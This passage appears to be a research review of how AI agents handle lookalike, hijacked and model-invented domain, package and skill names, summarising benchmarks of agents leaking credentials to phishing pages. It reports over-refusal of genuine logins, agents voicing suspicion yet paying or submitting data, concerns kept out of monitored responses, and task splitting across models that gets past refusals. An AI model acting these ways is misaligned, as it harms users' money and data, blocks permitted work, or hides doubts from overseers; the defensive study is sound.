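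Szurdi and Christin instead fitted a statistical model to their own domains and used it to estimate that 1,211 lookalikes owned by other people received about 800,000 misaddressed emails a year. To see what the owners did with such mail, they sent bait messages containing login details to typo domains. Somebody read a few of the messages, but they found very little sign that anyone tried to use the logins.

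Khan, Huo and colleagues (2015) found that a typical typosquatting event wastes 1.3 seconds of a website visitor's time. That fits with the large share of advertising pages, since most people see the mistake and go back. But the typical case is a poor guide to what happens when the rare visitor enters a password, and it would be an even worse guide for a program that sends an access key with its first request.

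### Packages, tools and skills

In a software registry, a mistaken name can do more damage, because installing a package often runs its code. For a 2016 thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded about 200 harmless packages to the public registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby, using names that people might enter by mistake. Each package sent him a notice when somebody installed it. He received notices from more than 17,000 different network addresses, and at least 43.6% of those machines had run his code with administrator rights.

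This number counts arrivals and shows what an attacker could have done with them. Comparable numbers are missing for websites. The count predates coding agents, so people and their scripts made these mistakes.

The npm package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, used the exact name of a real Postmark project rather than a misspelling. Postmark had published its project on GitHub, but somebody else had taken the name on npm, the JavaScript registry. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that the npm package had worked normally for 15 versions, and that the next version sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week, though a download doesn't show that anybody used it to send mail.

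An agent that compared the package's name with the name of Postmark's project would have found an exact match. The name led to the wrong party because npm and GitHub keep separate records of who owns each name. Checking the code once, during the first 15 versions, would not have helped either.

Agents can also load skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. In February 2026 Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public library for the agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills looked useful, but their instructions required an extra program that was malware.

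That makes 12% of the library malicious, but the figure can't fairly be compared with the 0.25% for domains. ClawHub was new and small, so one prolific attacker could fill a large part of it, and the percentage doesn't measure how often people installed those skills. Only a small minority of the malicious skills imitated another name, particularly ClawHub's own. Most offered to do a popular job, such as tracking cryptocurrency or summarising videos. ClawHavoc is therefore better evidence about how easily an attacker could publish on ClawHub than about lookalike names.

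### What carries over to agents?

None of these researchers measured how often AI agents reach lookalike names, so what follows is inference from their findings on people and ordinary software.

Agents don't type on a keyboard, which should remove most of the traffic that typosquatters traditionally relied on. A model can still produce a wrong name from memory, but an agent will more often copy an address from a message, a search result or a document. If the person who wrote the document mistyped the address, the agent will probably copy the error.

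Szurdi and Christin found a similar case, in which one address at a misspelled domain received a stream of CVs because somebody had put the wrong address in several job advertisements. The applicants may have copied the address correctly. Any agent that read the advertisements and applied on a user's behalf could have sent the user's CV to the same stranger.

Combosquatting looks like the bigger problem for agents. Kintis and colleagues point out that nobody types "-members" after a brand name by accident, so an attacker has to lure victims to such a domain through spam, social media or some other means. This makes combosquatting harder to use against people who type addresses themselves, but an agent that reads email and follows links spends much of its time where those lures appear. Wung and colleagues also found that combosquatting names were the most common kind of lookalike among those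 they classed as malicious.

A simple rule against such names would also block genuine ones. PayPal, for example, owned paypal-prepaid.com and used it to advertise prepaid cards. Kintis and colleagues asked companies to stop using such domains and use addresses like prepaid.paypal.com instead, because the owner of paypal.com controls every address ending in .paypal.com. In the printing firm's case, a new payment domain with an extra word in its name could easily have belonged to either the supplier or a thief.

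Agents also depend on addresses that somebody enters once and then forgets, such as the endpoint of a tool. The closest match in the email experiment was people who had mistyped the name of their outgoing mail server. Their email program sent every message to the wrong place until they corrected the setting. For 83% of them the problem lasted less than a day. The longest apparent case lasted 209 days, though it may have been spam that the filter missed. People notice quickly when their mail stops working, but an agent's owner might take much longer to notice an impostor endpoint that returned plausible answers.

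The existing surveys could easily miss an endpoint like that, because they mostly classify domains by their web pages. Wung and colleagues could not classify 48% of their lookalike domains because those domains had no web page. Many are probably unused, but a server can accept email or answer requests from programs without having a web page. Szurdi and Christin found that 43% of the registered typo names they examined could receive mail.

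An agent may see different content at a lookalike domain depending on which tool it uses. One domain in Kintis and colleagues' tests always showed a harmless parking page to a simple program, but sometimes redirected visitors that appeared to be using a browser. An agent's text-fetching tool might get the harmless page while its browser tool is sent elsewhere, so a check with the first wouldn't show that the address is safe to open with the second.

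A harness could compare each address with a list of well-known sites and stop when one nearly matches. This would catch many imitations of Google or PayPal, but the paper supplier is unlikely to be on the list. DomainLynx's results suggest that squatters target sites much less popular than the top 1,000, and Szurdi and colleagues found the same for misspellings a decade earlier. For a small supplier, the useful list would be the firm's own record of whom it pays.

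The number of lookalike domains in the world is a poor guide to the printing firm's risk. If the firm processes 1,000 invoices a year and one is a forgery with a lookalike address, its agent will meet one bad address in 1,000 invoices, whether there are two million such domains or only that one. That rate doesn't measure whether the model would notice the address. An operator could estimate the rate by comparing the addresses in its harness's logs with those of the suppliers it meant to pay.

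## Do agents notice that an address is wrong?

Agents sometimes notice a wrong address, but owners can't rely on them to do so. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, the better models caught most misspelled domains but usually accepted a correct domain on an unencrypted connection. Many agents wrote that a site looked suspicious and then gave it the user's data anyway.

In an early, informal test in 2025, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, a browser from Perplexity that can act for its user, to buy an Apple Watch there. The shop had an obviously wrong address and logo, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*. In some runs described in Guardio's *Scamlexity*, Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. In others, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase. Guardio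 also emailed Comet's user a link to a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. Comet opened the page without checking the address and helped the user fill in the login form. Guardio sells protection against scams and gave no counts, so its test is evidence that Comet could fail this way but not of how often it did.

### How CredLeakBench works

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured this more carefully. It used 15 invented services, including banks, shops and health portals, each with a true domain. An agent received made-up passwords and personal details for these services. The agent could open pages, submit forms and, in some tests, reply to emails. Everything ran in a simulator on a local computer.

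Each phishing case contained one of eight errors. The five address errors were a misspelled domain, a different domain ending, lookalike characters, the service's name under somebody else's domain, and a bare IP address instead of a domain. The other three were a page whose brand didn't match its domain, an unencrypted connection, and a certificate warning before the login form. Each phishing case was paired with a genuine case that had the same service and type of request, but the true address and a secure connection.

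The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submitted at least one piece of account data to the false site. Ahmed and colleagues measured this from a log of what the site received, not from the agent's own account of its behaviour. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine runs in which the agent submitted no form, whatever the reason. Both rates are necessary because an agent that never logs in anywhere would have a leak rate of zero but couldn't do the job.

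The tests covered Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.6-luna and two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The strongest models now available, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, are untested, and so is Claude Opus 5.5. These models may do better, but the results don't show by how much.

### Logging in and sorting email

In the directed setting, the user gives the agent an address and asks it to log in to a named service. In the autonomous setting, the agent sorts an inbox that contains one message, either phishing or genuine, among unrelated ones, and the user doesn't mention logging in.

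| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
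| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

The directed leak rates are lower than they would be for unaided agents, because in half of those cases the agent had the true domain or a tool that checked addresses. With no help or safety advice, leak rates ranged from 31.2% for Sonnet 5 to 86.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, and Opus 4.8 leaked in 46.9% of cases.

Opus 4.8 was worse at telling false sites from genuine ones when it sorted an inbox (the autonomous setting) than in the directed setting. Its leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%, so it mostly avoided logging in to anything. A better measure than the leak rate is how much more often it withheld data from false sites than from genuine ones, which was 62 percentage points in the directed setting and 10 in the autonomous one.

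"False refusal" is a slightly harsh name for this behaviour, because nobody had asked the agent to log in and many people would want an assistant only to mention a message from their bank. Still, the high rate of false refusals makes the 1.8% poor evidence that the agent is good at spotting phishing.

### Which errors do agents catch?

The leak rate depended heavily on the error. These are the directed results for four of the models:

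| What was wrong | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right domain, unencrypted connection | 90.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Right domain, certificate warning | 9.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Different ending | 43.8% | 34.4% | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| IP address instead of a domain | 34.4% | 6.2% | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Brand doesn't match the domain | 25.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
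| Service's name under another domain | 21.9% | 9.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| Lookalike characters | 15.6% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 21.9% |
| Misspelled domain | 9.4% | 6.2% | 37.5% | 18.8% |

There were only 32 cases for each error, so small differences mean little. But Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 clearly did better with misspellings than with different endings, probably because they could check the spelling against the name in the request. If the user asks for Meridian Revenue and the address is meridian-reenue.example, the model can see that a letter is missing. However, a model asked to log in to Kestrel Credit can't tell from the request whether the site is kestrel-credit.example or kestrel-credit.invalid.

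When the wrong address differed in its ending, three of the four models leaked in 40% to 50% of cases. The agents had no true domain to compare with in half of the cases, so they may have logged in nearly every time they lacked one and stopped when they had it. This is only a guess, because Ahmed and colleagues report results for the errors and the kinds of help separately.

Invented services are a fair stand-in for the printing firm's paper supplier, whose domain a model is unlikely to have learned in training. They are a worse stand-in for PayPal or Google, because agents would probably catch more imitations of those.

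A second experiment suggests that agents pay more attention to a page's content than to its address. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and added 53 legitimate ones. They tested six models, some newer than those in CredLeakBench, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Depending on the model, agents took the harmful final step, such as making a payment or submitting a password, on 11% to 35% of the scam sites. Hiding the address from three of the models raised this rate by only two percentage points, which could be chance. Of the responses that warned about a site, 3.2% cited only the address.

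The agents may still have been able to read addresses. Wu, Liu and colleagues made sure that every scam site displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step, such as a rental deposit that didn't count towards the rent, so an agent had less need to check the address. In ScamWorld, agents complied with only 2% of requests for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. CredLeakBench's leak rates are much higher, possibly because many of its false pages differ from the genuine ones only in the address.

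The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that involved a payment. This is more worrying for the printing firm, because its agent has a payment to make and a competent forger's page would have no odd fees or private payees for it to notice.

### The right name on a bad connection

A model may be able to notice a hijack if the hijacker lacks a valid certificate, because the false server can then offer only an unencrypted connection or a certificate that causes a warning. There may be nothing to notice if the hijacker has a valid certificate, as in the KLAYswap and Celer thefts.

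CredLeakBench includes both of these with the right hostname, which makes them the closest available test of a hijacked connection. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9.4% of misspelled-domain cases and in 90.6% of cases with the right hostname but an unencrypted connection. All seven models leaked in more than 80% of the unencrypted cases. In the autonomous setting, Opus 4.8 rarely logged in at all and leaked in 12.5% of the unencrypted cases, while GPT-5-mini leaked in 56.2%.

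Ahmed and colleagues explain that agents that do check an address compare the hostname but ignore whether the address starts with http or https. An instruction to compare domains doesn't fix this, because the domains match. With that instruction, Opus 4.8 leaked in 12.0% of directed phishing cases and Sonnet 5 in 12.5%. Unencrypted (http) cases made up 12.5% of the total, so they could account for almost all of the remaining leaks.

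The models reacted to certificate warnings more often, but only Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did so reliably. The other five leaked in at least half of the directed cases with a warning. Of the eight errors, GPT-5-mini did worse only on the unencrypted connection.

Ahmed and colleagues simulated all of this by changing the start of the displayed address or putting a warning page before the login form, without intercepting any connection. A real harness might also reject the certificate or refuse an unencrypted connection itself, leaving the model no decision to make.

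In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight browser agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Google's Project Mariner and Claude for Chrome. In one test, they built a site and asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on it. One of the two listings linked to a page with a self-signed certificate, which the server's operator had signed and no certificate authority had vouched for. A hijacker who can't deceive a certificate authority could still make a self-signed certificate.

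Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* summarises the results. One model clicked through the browser's warning to the page, much as some MyEtherWallet visitors did in 2018. One agent gave no warning for expired or self-signed certificates, and two gave none for revoked certificates. But all eight agents either switched unencrypted connections to encrypted ones or blocked them. The 90.6% therefore shouldn't apply directly to products like these, though it could matter for a simpler harness that accepts any address the model writes.

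Six of the eight agents also showed no warning at a known phishing test page, although ordinary browsers check addresses against lists of dangerous sites. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) gives a general reason why browser protections can fail here: they assume a person sees each page and performs each action. A warning page is designed to make a person hesitate, but a model processes it like any other page with a button, unless the harness stops the agent there.

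The products have probably changed since these tests in 2025, and one case of a model clicking through a warning isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. There seems to be no published test of agents under real DNS tampering or during a false BGP announcement. Such a test would need to cover every step from the false answer to the harness's certificate check and whatever the agent does after an error, while CredLeakBench covers only the model's part.

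### Supplying the right name

In CredLeakBench, Ahmed and colleagues helped agents most by giving them the service's true domain and telling them to compare it with the page's domain before entering a password. For GPT-5-mini in the directed setting, this cut leaks from 71.9% to 22.4%. False refusals also fell, from 25.0% to 1.6%, presumably because the model could confirm that a site was genuine. A tool that compared the two domains for the model reduced leaks slightly further, to 18.8%.

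General advice to act safely and use good judgement did very little to prevent leaks. With this advice, GPT-5-mini leaked in 70.3% of directed cases, and Opus 4.8's leak rate rose from 46.9% to 53.6%. This is roughly what one would expect from the earlier argument about identical text, since advice to be careful contains no information about which domain is right.

More cautious requests from the user reduced leaks, but usually stopped genuine logins as well. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to check the address first, directed leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4% and false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. Six of the seven models leaked less often when the user said to hurry than when the request was neutral, while Llama leaked more often.

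Warnings seem to work better when the page itself contains evidence. In ScamWorld, adding one sentence telling the agent that some sites may be scams cut harmful actions by 24 percentage points and lowered completion on legitimate sites by only three points. 1Password reported that critical failures in its own benchmark fell from 65 to two when it gave models a 1,200-word security guide. The company has an interest in the subject because it sells a password manager, but its result is consistent with ScamWorld's. However, according to the abstract of *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, plainly designed malicious sites obtained data from agents whose instructions told them not to share it.

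It isn't clear whether the true domain would help without the instruction to compare, though an experiment on older software suggests it might not help much. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called AgentBait on five open-source agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o. The attack pages used tricks such as fake official notices, rewards and deadlines to get agents to disclose data, download files or grant permissions. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

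In some AgentBait tasks, the page contradicted correct information in the agent's instructions, but the agents made hardly any use of that information. For example, the instructions could give Bank of America's domain as bankofamerica.com, while the request came from bankofanerica.com. When the page's request seemed to fit the user's task, the attack succeeded 72.4% of the time with a contradiction and 75.2% without one. When the request clearly conflicted with the task, the figures were 53.4% and 55.4%. Some of the contradictions concerned other facts, such as whether an account was frozen, so this isn't a pure test of whether agents notice a wrong address.

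Half of CredLeakBench's cases are phishing, whereas the printing firm might get one forgery in 1,000 invoices. If GPT-5-mini's rates with the true domain supplied also held for invoices, the agent would abandon about 16 genuine payments and have a 78% chance of stopping the forged one. That is probably tolerable if an employee can deal with the 16. Opus 4.8, also given the true domain, didn't abandon any genuine logins, but that condition had only 64 genuine cases, too few to show what would happen over 1,000 invoices.

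An agent that stops a bad payment still leaves the real bill unpaid. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a third set of tests in which the phishing message was about a task that really needed doing. The agent could find the true address or domain in its account records or an older email. To succeed, it had to log in at the true site without giving the false site any data. Success rates ranged from 0% to 27.7%.

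GPT-5-mini had the highest success rate, 27.7%, but it leaked in another 10.4% of cases and left the rest unfinished. It succeeded more often when its records contained the full login address (38.1%) than when an old email gave only the domain (17.3%). Opus 4.8 never leaked and never succeeded. In 722 of 768 cases it reported the problem and stopped, which many owners would accept. But it also failed to submit a form in 91.7% of the genuine cases in this set, so they would get a lot of reports. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignored the message in 559 cases, and a user who relied on it might not learn that a bill was due.

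The success rates leave out cases with a certificate warning because the simulator had no other trusted route to those services. An agent would also lack one in a real hijack, when even the correct address in its records leads to the hijacker.

### Does suspicion stop an agent?

In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that suspect a fraud stop before typing in a card number, as a person usually would. Their benchmark, Scammer4U, contains 91 fake sites that try to collect data such as passwords, card numbers and US social security numbers. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout for about 7,500 sessions in all, some of them on harmless sites.

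Without privacy guidance, the agents gave up highly sensitive data in 72.7% of sessions. The strongest guidance, which told them to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe, reduced this to 49.4%. Roy and colleagues had announced in advance that they would count a reduction of 30 percentage points as enough, but the actual reduction was 23.3 points.

Roy and colleagues report in their abstract that, with the strongest guidance, agents submitted the data in 35.9% of sessions where they had voiced suspicion and 66.1% of sessions where they had not. Suspicion therefore goes with fewer leaks but doesn't reliably stop them. These figures also imply that agents voiced suspicion in a little over half of the sessions. The comparison can't show that voicing suspicion made an agent more careful, because the sites that aroused suspicion may have been the more obvious fakes.

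Some of the suspicion also came too late to help. The study's title is based on a remark by Llama 4 Scout, which wrote "I strongly suspect that this website is a scam" after it had submitted a social security number and a card number. If the judging model counted many remarks like this, the 35.9% partly measures agents that recognised the fraud only afterwards. The user loses the money either way, but these agents would need to check for fraud earlier, rather than learn to act on suspicions they already have.

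ScamWorld shows the order of events more clearly, because Wu, Liu and colleagues checked what agents wrote before the final action. In 220 of the 492 episodes in which an agent took the harmful step (45%), it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a payment to a private individual for a rental and then sent it. Agents that voiced a concern and then went ahead mostly cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. After voicing a concern, agents still paid in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), but went ahead in only three of 360 episodes that involved passwords, card details or wallet access.

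The last figure looks inconsistent with Scammer4U's 35.9%. The models and pages were different, and ScamWorld's models are mostly newer, so agents may have become better at acting on suspicion when passwords are involved, though not when payments are.

The owner may never see the concern. In 164 of the 220 ScamWorld episodes, it appeared in the model's reasoning but not in any response the model wrote as it worked, so a monitor that read only the responses would have missed it. Roy and colleagues conclude that a defence should intercept the submission rather than wait for the agent to report a problem.

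AgentBait and LoginTrap can't settle whether agents notice a wrong address, because neither measured whether agents became suspicious and then disclosed information anyway. Wu, Hong and colleagues counted outright refusals, which explained 72.4% of AgentBait's failed attacks. The rest failed because of timeouts and other technical problems. For *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put false login prompts on copies of 80 real web pages, gave agents ordinary tasks there and recorded only the agents' actions. Averaged over four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, agents followed the false prompt in 93% of tasks and entered private data in 86%. Few agents that started the login stopped before giving anything away, and the logs show half-filled forms and returns to the original task rather than clear signs of doubt.

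In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 computer tasks to study when agents refuse. The instructions were harmless, and the harm came from the surroundings or from carrying out the task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 75.0% of the 64 tasks about phishing for passwords, and Claude 4.5 Opus did in 57.8%. These rates are somewhat higher than they would be for a single run, because a task counted as harmful if any of three runs went wrong.

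When the two Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. After that they seldom reconsidered, even when the danger was visible on the screen. In one case Opus recognized that a site was for gambling and still wrote the strategy guide the user had asked for. This timing is bad for catching a wrong address. When the printing firm's owner asks the agent to pay an invoice, the request is legitimate, and the false payment page appears only several steps later.

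Dividing the work among several models led to more harmful outcomes. In one arrangement, GPT-5 split each task into small steps and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried them out, and the share of phishing tasks that ended in harm rose from 75.0% to 98.4%. Ding and colleagues then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone and gave it the list of small steps in place of the user's request. Harmful outcomes rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. A model told only to type a password into a box has less chance of noticing who will receive the password.

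## What happens when the model invents a name or follows one that has lapsed?

If the paper supplier's invoice gives no web address, the printing firm's agent has to find one itself. The model may produce one from memory, and it may be an invented name that the supplier never registered. Or the agent may take an address from a search result, and the company that owned the domain may have closed and let it lapse. In both cases the agent can use the wrong address without a forged invoice or a hijack.

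An unregistered name does little harm, because the resolver or package registry returns an error. Once a stranger registers it, the lookup succeeds and the certificate can be valid, as with a lookalike domain. The risk therefore depends both on how often models produce unregistered names, which researchers know much more about, and on how often attackers register them.

### Invented packages

The best measurements of how often models invent names are for software packages. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. Security researchers call it "slopsquatting" when an attacker registers a name that models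 invent.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had also invented 3.6%, so the best result had not improved in about two years. The improvement was among open models, where DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%, was level with its commercial rivals.

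These rates depend on how researchers count. Churilov first reported 4.6% to 6.1%, using old package lists and treating some correct code as wrong, because the name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. Checking against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Churilov also measured how often people register invented names. A list of the 104 names that all five models had invented was public by mistake for about six months. In that time, people registered one of those 104 names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. One of the 25 new packages contained malware, and the registry removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22.

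If 4% of package mentions use invented names and strangers register 1% of those names, about four mentions in 10,000 lead to a stranger's package. This assumes that the registered names come up as often as the other invented names. An attacker would presumably prefer names that come up often, so the rate could rise quickly if slopsquatting became popular. Registries limit the damage by blocking some names. PyPI, the Python registry, reported that its existing rules left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on Churilov's original list open to registration.

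At least 23 of the invented names had once belonged to packages containing malware. The models suggested these names even though the registries had already removed the malware.

### One invented name in 237 repositories

An invented name can outlast the conversation that produced it. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces a case from the security company Aikido. In October 2025, somebody added 47 model-written skills to a public collection on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Nobody seems to have reviewed them. At least two of the skills told agents to run a package called react-codeshift. No such package existed, but the name resembles two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

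Other people then copied the collection. About 100 copies kept the file where it was, one user put it in more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name on npm that day with an empty package so an attacker couldn't.

According to Eriksen, a package like this normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automatic copying and security scans, and none after that. This one had about 74 on the first day and then between one and four a day for the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but there were only 12 of them, and download counts don't show whether an agent, a person or a slow scanner made them.

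A model invented the name react-codeshift once, and every later agent that used the skill containing it would have copied the name correctly from the skill's instructions. Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only addresses already in the conversation, but that rule wouldn't stop an invented address in a skill, because loading the skill puts the address in the conversation.

Companies publish such mistakes on their own websites too. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a search of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found 8,265 files written to help AI agents read those sites, and 120 of the files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. A model may have invented these names, or a company may have renamed a package or made a copying error.

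Placeholder domains, which stand in for real addresses in examples, cause a similar problem. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found 349 skills and 359,000 GitHub files containing placeholder domains that were sending some visitors to scams. Anyone writing an example can avoid this by using example.com, which nobody can buy.

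### Asking a model where to log in

In July 2025 Netcraft, a company that finds and removes fake websites, asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. It used ordinary questions, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 97 different domains:

- 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand.
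- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive.
- Five (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the model gave it, so they don't support its conclusion that more than one user in three could be sent to a site the brand doesn't own. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a bank, giving the right domain 95 times and a different wrong one each of the other five times. Five of the six domains are wrong, but only 5% of the answers are. The 29% also combines domains that anyone could have bought with domains that somebody already owned.

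Still, models in the test gave wrong login addresses in reply to simple questions. They did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global companies, which Netcraft says is because the smaller institutions are less likely to appear in training data. The paper supplier is more obscure than any of them, so a model that tries to recall its payment page will probably be guessing.

### Unit 42's 2.1 million addresses

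The largest study of invented web addresses is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covers 913 brands and 685,339 prompts. Two models answered each prompt at three levels of randomness and produced 2.1 million different addresses. The lookup failed for 809,455 of these addresses (37.28%), and threat-intelligence systems flagged 13,229 (0.61%) as malicious.

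The 37.28% figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent would go wrong today. Both models were small, cheap ones from the first half of 2025. Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses in language models, which makes sense for finding as many invented names as possible but not for measuring ordinary use. It also discarded every answer that gave no address or expressed ignorance, so the figure leaves out the times a model declined to guess.

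One of the two models produced unresolved addresses 44.6% of the time and the other 27.5%. Even at the lowest randomness setting, 34.6% of addresses failed, so many invented addresses seem to be the model's most likely answer rather than a result of random sampling.

Most of the unresolved addresses would be of no use to a squatter, as Unit 42's breakdown shows. The examples here are made up:

| What the model invented | Example | Share of unresolved addresses | Could a stranger register it? |
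|---|---|---|---|
| A page on an existing domain | example.com/refunds | 49.7% | No |
| A subdomain of an existing domain | refunds.example.com | 39.5% | No |
| A whole domain | example-refunds.com | 10.8% | Yes |

The first row is puzzling because DNS looks up only the domain, so an invented page on a working site should produce a "page not found" message rather than a failed lookup. Unit 42 may have counted both kinds of failure, or the domains may have had no working address.

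Unit 42's figure of about 250,000 domains open to attackers is harder to accept. The last row of the table amounts to some 87,630 addresses, and each contains only one domain that somebody could register, so they can't contain 250,000 such domains. Unit 42 says it got its figure by taking the parent domain of every unresolved address and keeping the unregistered ones, yet it also says the parent domains in the middle row exist. Unless it misclassified many addresses, the true number is below 90,000.

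The count of 13,229 malicious addresses doesn't measure how many invented names attackers have registered. The addresses already existed when the models produced them, so a model may have remembered some from its training data instead of inventing them. Some could also be genuine sites that attackers had broken into. An agent that opened one would be at risk in any of these cases.

### Two fake postal services

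Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. On 8 March 2026, its models produced 13 addresses at a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Both models produced the domain, even at the lowest level of randomness. An attacker registered it on 31 March, and Unit 42 detected the registration the same day. The attacker put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details, bank transfers and identity data.

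In the other postal case, the models produced a domain on 18 February that looked like the address of a postal service's app. An attacker registered it 51 days later, on 10 April, and used it to offer a malicious Android app. The page claimed a rating of 4.8 stars and more than two million users.

These are useful early warnings, and a postal service that had seen the list could have bought the domains first. But the cases are weak evidence that attackers are exploiting names that models invent, although Unit 42 presents them as proof.

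In the first case, files left on the server show that the attacker used an AI coding assistant to help build the fake shop, but Unit 42 reports no evidence that the assistant suggested the domain. People were adding plausible words to brand names long before language models could, as the earlier counts of lookalike domains show. An attacker imitating a postal app and a model asked for the address of one could easily come up with the same name independently.

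One of Unit 42's examples supports this explanation. On 1 April 2025, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates, about 11 months before the models produced the same name. One of the two models didn't come out until June 2025, so the attacker can't have got the name from it. Unit 42 reasonably sees this as confirmation that such names are predictable, but the case also shows that an attacker could come up with one without that model.

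Chance may also explain some of the matches. Unit 42 was watching a very long list of plausible names for 913 brands, and squatters constantly register names resembling well-known brands. A better test would compare the domains on the list with equally plausible ones that the models hadn't produced. If attackers registered the listed domains more often, that would be some evidence that models influence which names attackers register. Unit 42 reports no such comparison, and none of its cases includes a victim whom a model sent to the site.

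### Repositories and skills

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a July 2026 paper on "HalluSquatting", Spira, Cohen and colleagues studied invented names that are closer to an agent's ordinary work. In their scenario, a user asks an agent to copy a repository or install a skill and gives only its everyday name. A GitHub repository's full name includes its owner, which users often don't remember, so the agent has to supply the missing part.

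The paper's headline rates of wrong names are up to 85% for repositories and up to 100% for skills, but the results varied greatly with the age of the project. Six models, working from memory, named the wrong owner in 0.9% of attempts for five famous repositories from 2013 to 2018 and in 92.4% of attempts for ten popular repositories from 2025. The models had presumably seen the old projects in training but not most of the new ones.

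An attacker could claim only some of the wrong names. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the model named an owner whose account didn't exist, so an attacker could have created it. Many of the other answers named a real but unrelated owner or contained an obvious placeholder.

Spira and colleagues had the agent OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, try to install 14 skills from the public library ClawHub, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose an identifier that nobody had registered. It found the right skill in the other 13.

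Spira and colleagues also tested whether a false repository or skill could make an agent do harm. With an ethics board's approval, they registered some of the names and published harmless copies of the originals under them, adding malicious instructions only on their own machines. Six coding assistants fetched the false repository and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. Three personal assistants installed a false skill and carried out its instructions in 40% to 100% of trials, with ten trials per test. The lowest rate for a false skill came from OpenClaw running a GPT-5.4 model, which inspected the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused. A model-level guardrail can therefore still help after an agent fetches the wrong name, if the files look suspicious.

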